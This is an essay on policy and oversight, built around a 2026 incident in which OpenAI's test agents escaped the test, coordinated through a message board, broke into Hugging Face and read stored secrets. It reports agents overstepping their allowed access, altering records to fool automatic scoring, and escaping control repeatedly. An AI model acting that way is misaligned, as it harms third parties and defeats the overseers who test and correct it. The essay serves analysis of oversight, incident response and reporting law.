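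At Hugging Face, all six steps from collection to response worked, but only after the intruder was inside. At OpenAI, collection worked from May. Interpretation partly worked on 27 June, when responders identified what the agents were doing but did not see how serious it was. They may have found the alert unremarkable because they expected hacking during a hacking test, just as Israeli analysts expected tanks at the canal during an Egyptian exercise. But the test did not call for the agents to coordinate through a message board or move through OpenAI's network.

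To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms. Even so, weak evidence could have justified a pause. Suppose, hypothetically, that pausing the test for a day would have cost $200,000 and reliably prevented a $40 million break-in at another company. The response threshold, the probability of a break-in above which a pause is worth its cost, would then be 0.5%. Staff who ask whether they need to stop a test will usually look for much stronger evidence than a 0.5% chance.

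Communication failed next. According to OpenAI, on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call responders had found it eight days earlier. The response that day was substantial, but it addressed weaknesses in the software, not the agents' behaviour. On 8 July, one day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet by another route.

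OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. The American government had a similar difficulty in 2001 with foreign attackers who were already inside the country.

OpenAI is changing its procedures and plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, what response each level of severity requires and which teams must take part. It will also specify who can decide to pause a test, isolate a system, notify victims or allow work to resume. These changes address the failures of 27 June and 5 July quite directly. Their success will depend partly on whether one person has the authority to stop a test or that authority is spread across several teams, as responsibility for the 9/11 leads was.

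Most of what is known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had handled the incident, so their account covers the agents in much more depth than the people supervising them.

### When several organisations must respond

Between 13 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it. OpenAI had the attackers' records during that time but did not know about its own part in the attack. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face had just described autonomous agents that seemed to be using security-research tools, and OpenAI had been running similar agents. Other developers also run tests with such agents, so OpenAI had no reason to be sure the agents were its own, but searching its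 records would have taken little effort.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies neglect this kind of joint response. The policies focus on prevention, through tests, conditions for releasing a model and limits on its use. Their triggers mostly set out what one company should do about its own models. In a crisis, companies and governments would therefore be discussing a joint response for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

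Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. Everyone benefits when companies can respond together, but the company that slows its work or keeps staff in reserve bears the burden. Managers also dislike fixed triggers, which take away their freedom to decide case by case. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, participants contributed much less to a common effort when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even if they all preferred to cooperate.

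The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

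A plan for this case might have required every developer running hacking tests to pause them and search its records within a day of another company reporting an attack by unidentified agents. If OpenAI had done this on 17 July, it would have been too late to prevent the break-in, which had ended four days earlier, but it might have prevented further damage to its own systems. On 19 July, agents read 956 items from a store of keys and other secrets within three hours after the alert.

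The registry could also have helped Hugging Face investigate. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran a downloadable model on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A smaller victim might not have had the equipment or skill to do this. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams, which the two companies could have arranged in advance.

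Because a company would lose money when it ignored a trigger, the bonds might encourage companies to set their triggers high or word them vaguely. The authority would therefore need enough expertise to reject weak plans. Mengesha also accepts that false alarms would damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards.

### Who must be told

Hugging Face and OpenAI both made the intrusion public, but American law probably did not require OpenAI to report it. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, requires reports of certain incidents, and Counsel Stack reproduces the provision. The European Union's AI Act has a separate reporting duty, which act legal quotes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

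| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models, the most capable kind | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk |
| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
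| How fast | Within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| What the recipient must do | Review the report, and from 2027 send the governor and legislature a yearly anonymised summary | The reporting clause sets no task. |
| What the recipient can do | Pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies | Demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and seek fines |

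California's definition, which New York and Illinois also use, is narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the intrusion met all these conditions, and thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest to establish. They also object that reporting should help to start an investigation, but a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether the conditions apply.

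On 10 August an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later OpenAI published evidence that agents had tried to alter their records to fool the automatic scoring, though it found little sign that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The evidence strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, but does not help settle the question of catastrophic risk.

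Even under a wider definition, the reporting deadline would have come too late in this case. If the duty had covered what OpenAI's staff found on 27 June, the company would have had until 12 July to report it, one day after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The report could have been very short, since the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The emergency office would have had to review the report, but the reporting section gives it no power to stop a test.

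The European authority can do more. According to The Next Web, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the unit responsible has only 36 people, and the phrase "without undue delay" leaves room for argument about timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concerns a separate incident from the spring, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused website and exchanged messages there. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when.

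After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state followed in November with its own proposals, which are not yet law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting, independent checks during training as well as after release, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power would give the state authority it now lacks, but it would be of little use in a fast-moving incident if the first report could still arrive two weeks late.

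California also sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair business practices law. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the attorney general alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped, told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give full details. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem.

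The prospect of a lawsuit may make companies more careful, but also less willing to publish the warnings they missed, since a court could use those warnings as evidence. The European Commission has tried to reduce this fear by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Easterly's weekly council

In an article that the Oman Observer carried in August, Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compared the incidents of summer 2026 with the missed warnings of 2001. She proposed that the federal government convene a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would join senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of foreign models.

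The council would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what to do next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and alert the president to the gravest risks. Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. Her agency had already brought rival companies together to share information about threats, but she says the effort lacked "cadence and consequence".

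Easterly cites the 9/11 Commission on the failure of imagination, but her main remedy better fits the Commission's findings on management. Those attending Richard Clarke's meeting on 5 July 2001 received a warning, but the meeting led to no decision. An accountable official who received the assessment every week would have to make a decision or explain why not.

The plan would take fairly little of leaders' time, because one official would read one assessment a week. Getting council members to take part might be harder, and busy executives could send deputies with no authority to commit their companies. Still, a regular meeting gives people a reason to ask questions beforehand. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board in early July, but if one of them had been preparing for a council meeting that week, he might have asked about recent alerts, and the on-call responders could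 have told him about the board.

Warning fatigue is a more serious problem. The council's focus on the most dangerous plausible explanation comes close to the worst-case analysis that Betts criticised. The official would read 52 assessments a year, and most would probably describe disasters that never happen. Including the evidence against each scenario should help. The council could also report that nothing important had changed, as the Watch Committee did during the Cold War.

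Mengesha cautions that without continuous funding and skilled staff, warning systems decay into periodic check-ins that provide neither early warning nor useful intelligence. The Watch Committee and its predecessor meeting lasted about 25 years, so a weekly meeting can outlast the crisis that prompted it. But the committee still existed in October 1973, when American analysts failed to expect the Arab-Israeli war.

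The plan's main weakness is that the official would have no authority over companies. None of the three powers would let the White House stop a developer's test or obtain its records. Companies might cooperate, as Easterly says they did with her agency, and they may be more open in a private meeting than in a dispute after an attack. But members of Congress had little success when they demanded key records from OpenAI after the intrusion, according to Mission Local. Without a new law, the official could be responsible for a danger that only the company can stop, much as Tenet could declare war on al-Qaeda but had no control over the other agencies' budgets.

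A weekly meeting would also be too slow for an attack in progress. The Decoder reports that the agents' actions against Hugging Face took two and a half days, and a weekly meeting has only about a 36% chance of falling within an attack of that length. But OpenAI's staff saw the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in, which left time for at least six meetings. The council is therefore better suited to strategic warning, such as noticing that agents in several companies have begun to escape from tests. Someone inside each company would still need the authority to stop a test at once.

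### The lack of a federal law

Congress could give a federal official the powers that Easterly's plan lacks, but in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive AI law, according to Mission Local. In 2024 eight members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to criticise SB 1047, a state bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it. Representative Ro Khanna does not regret opposing the bill. He thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, and wants an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that he says caused the intrusion.

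Arnold and Llerena also expect the federal government to lead when a model threatens national security, since states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. But some state laws restrict what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI models. A warning about an unreleased model, such as the model that did most to drive the Hugging Face attack, could therefore stay with a state office that has no power to act on it.
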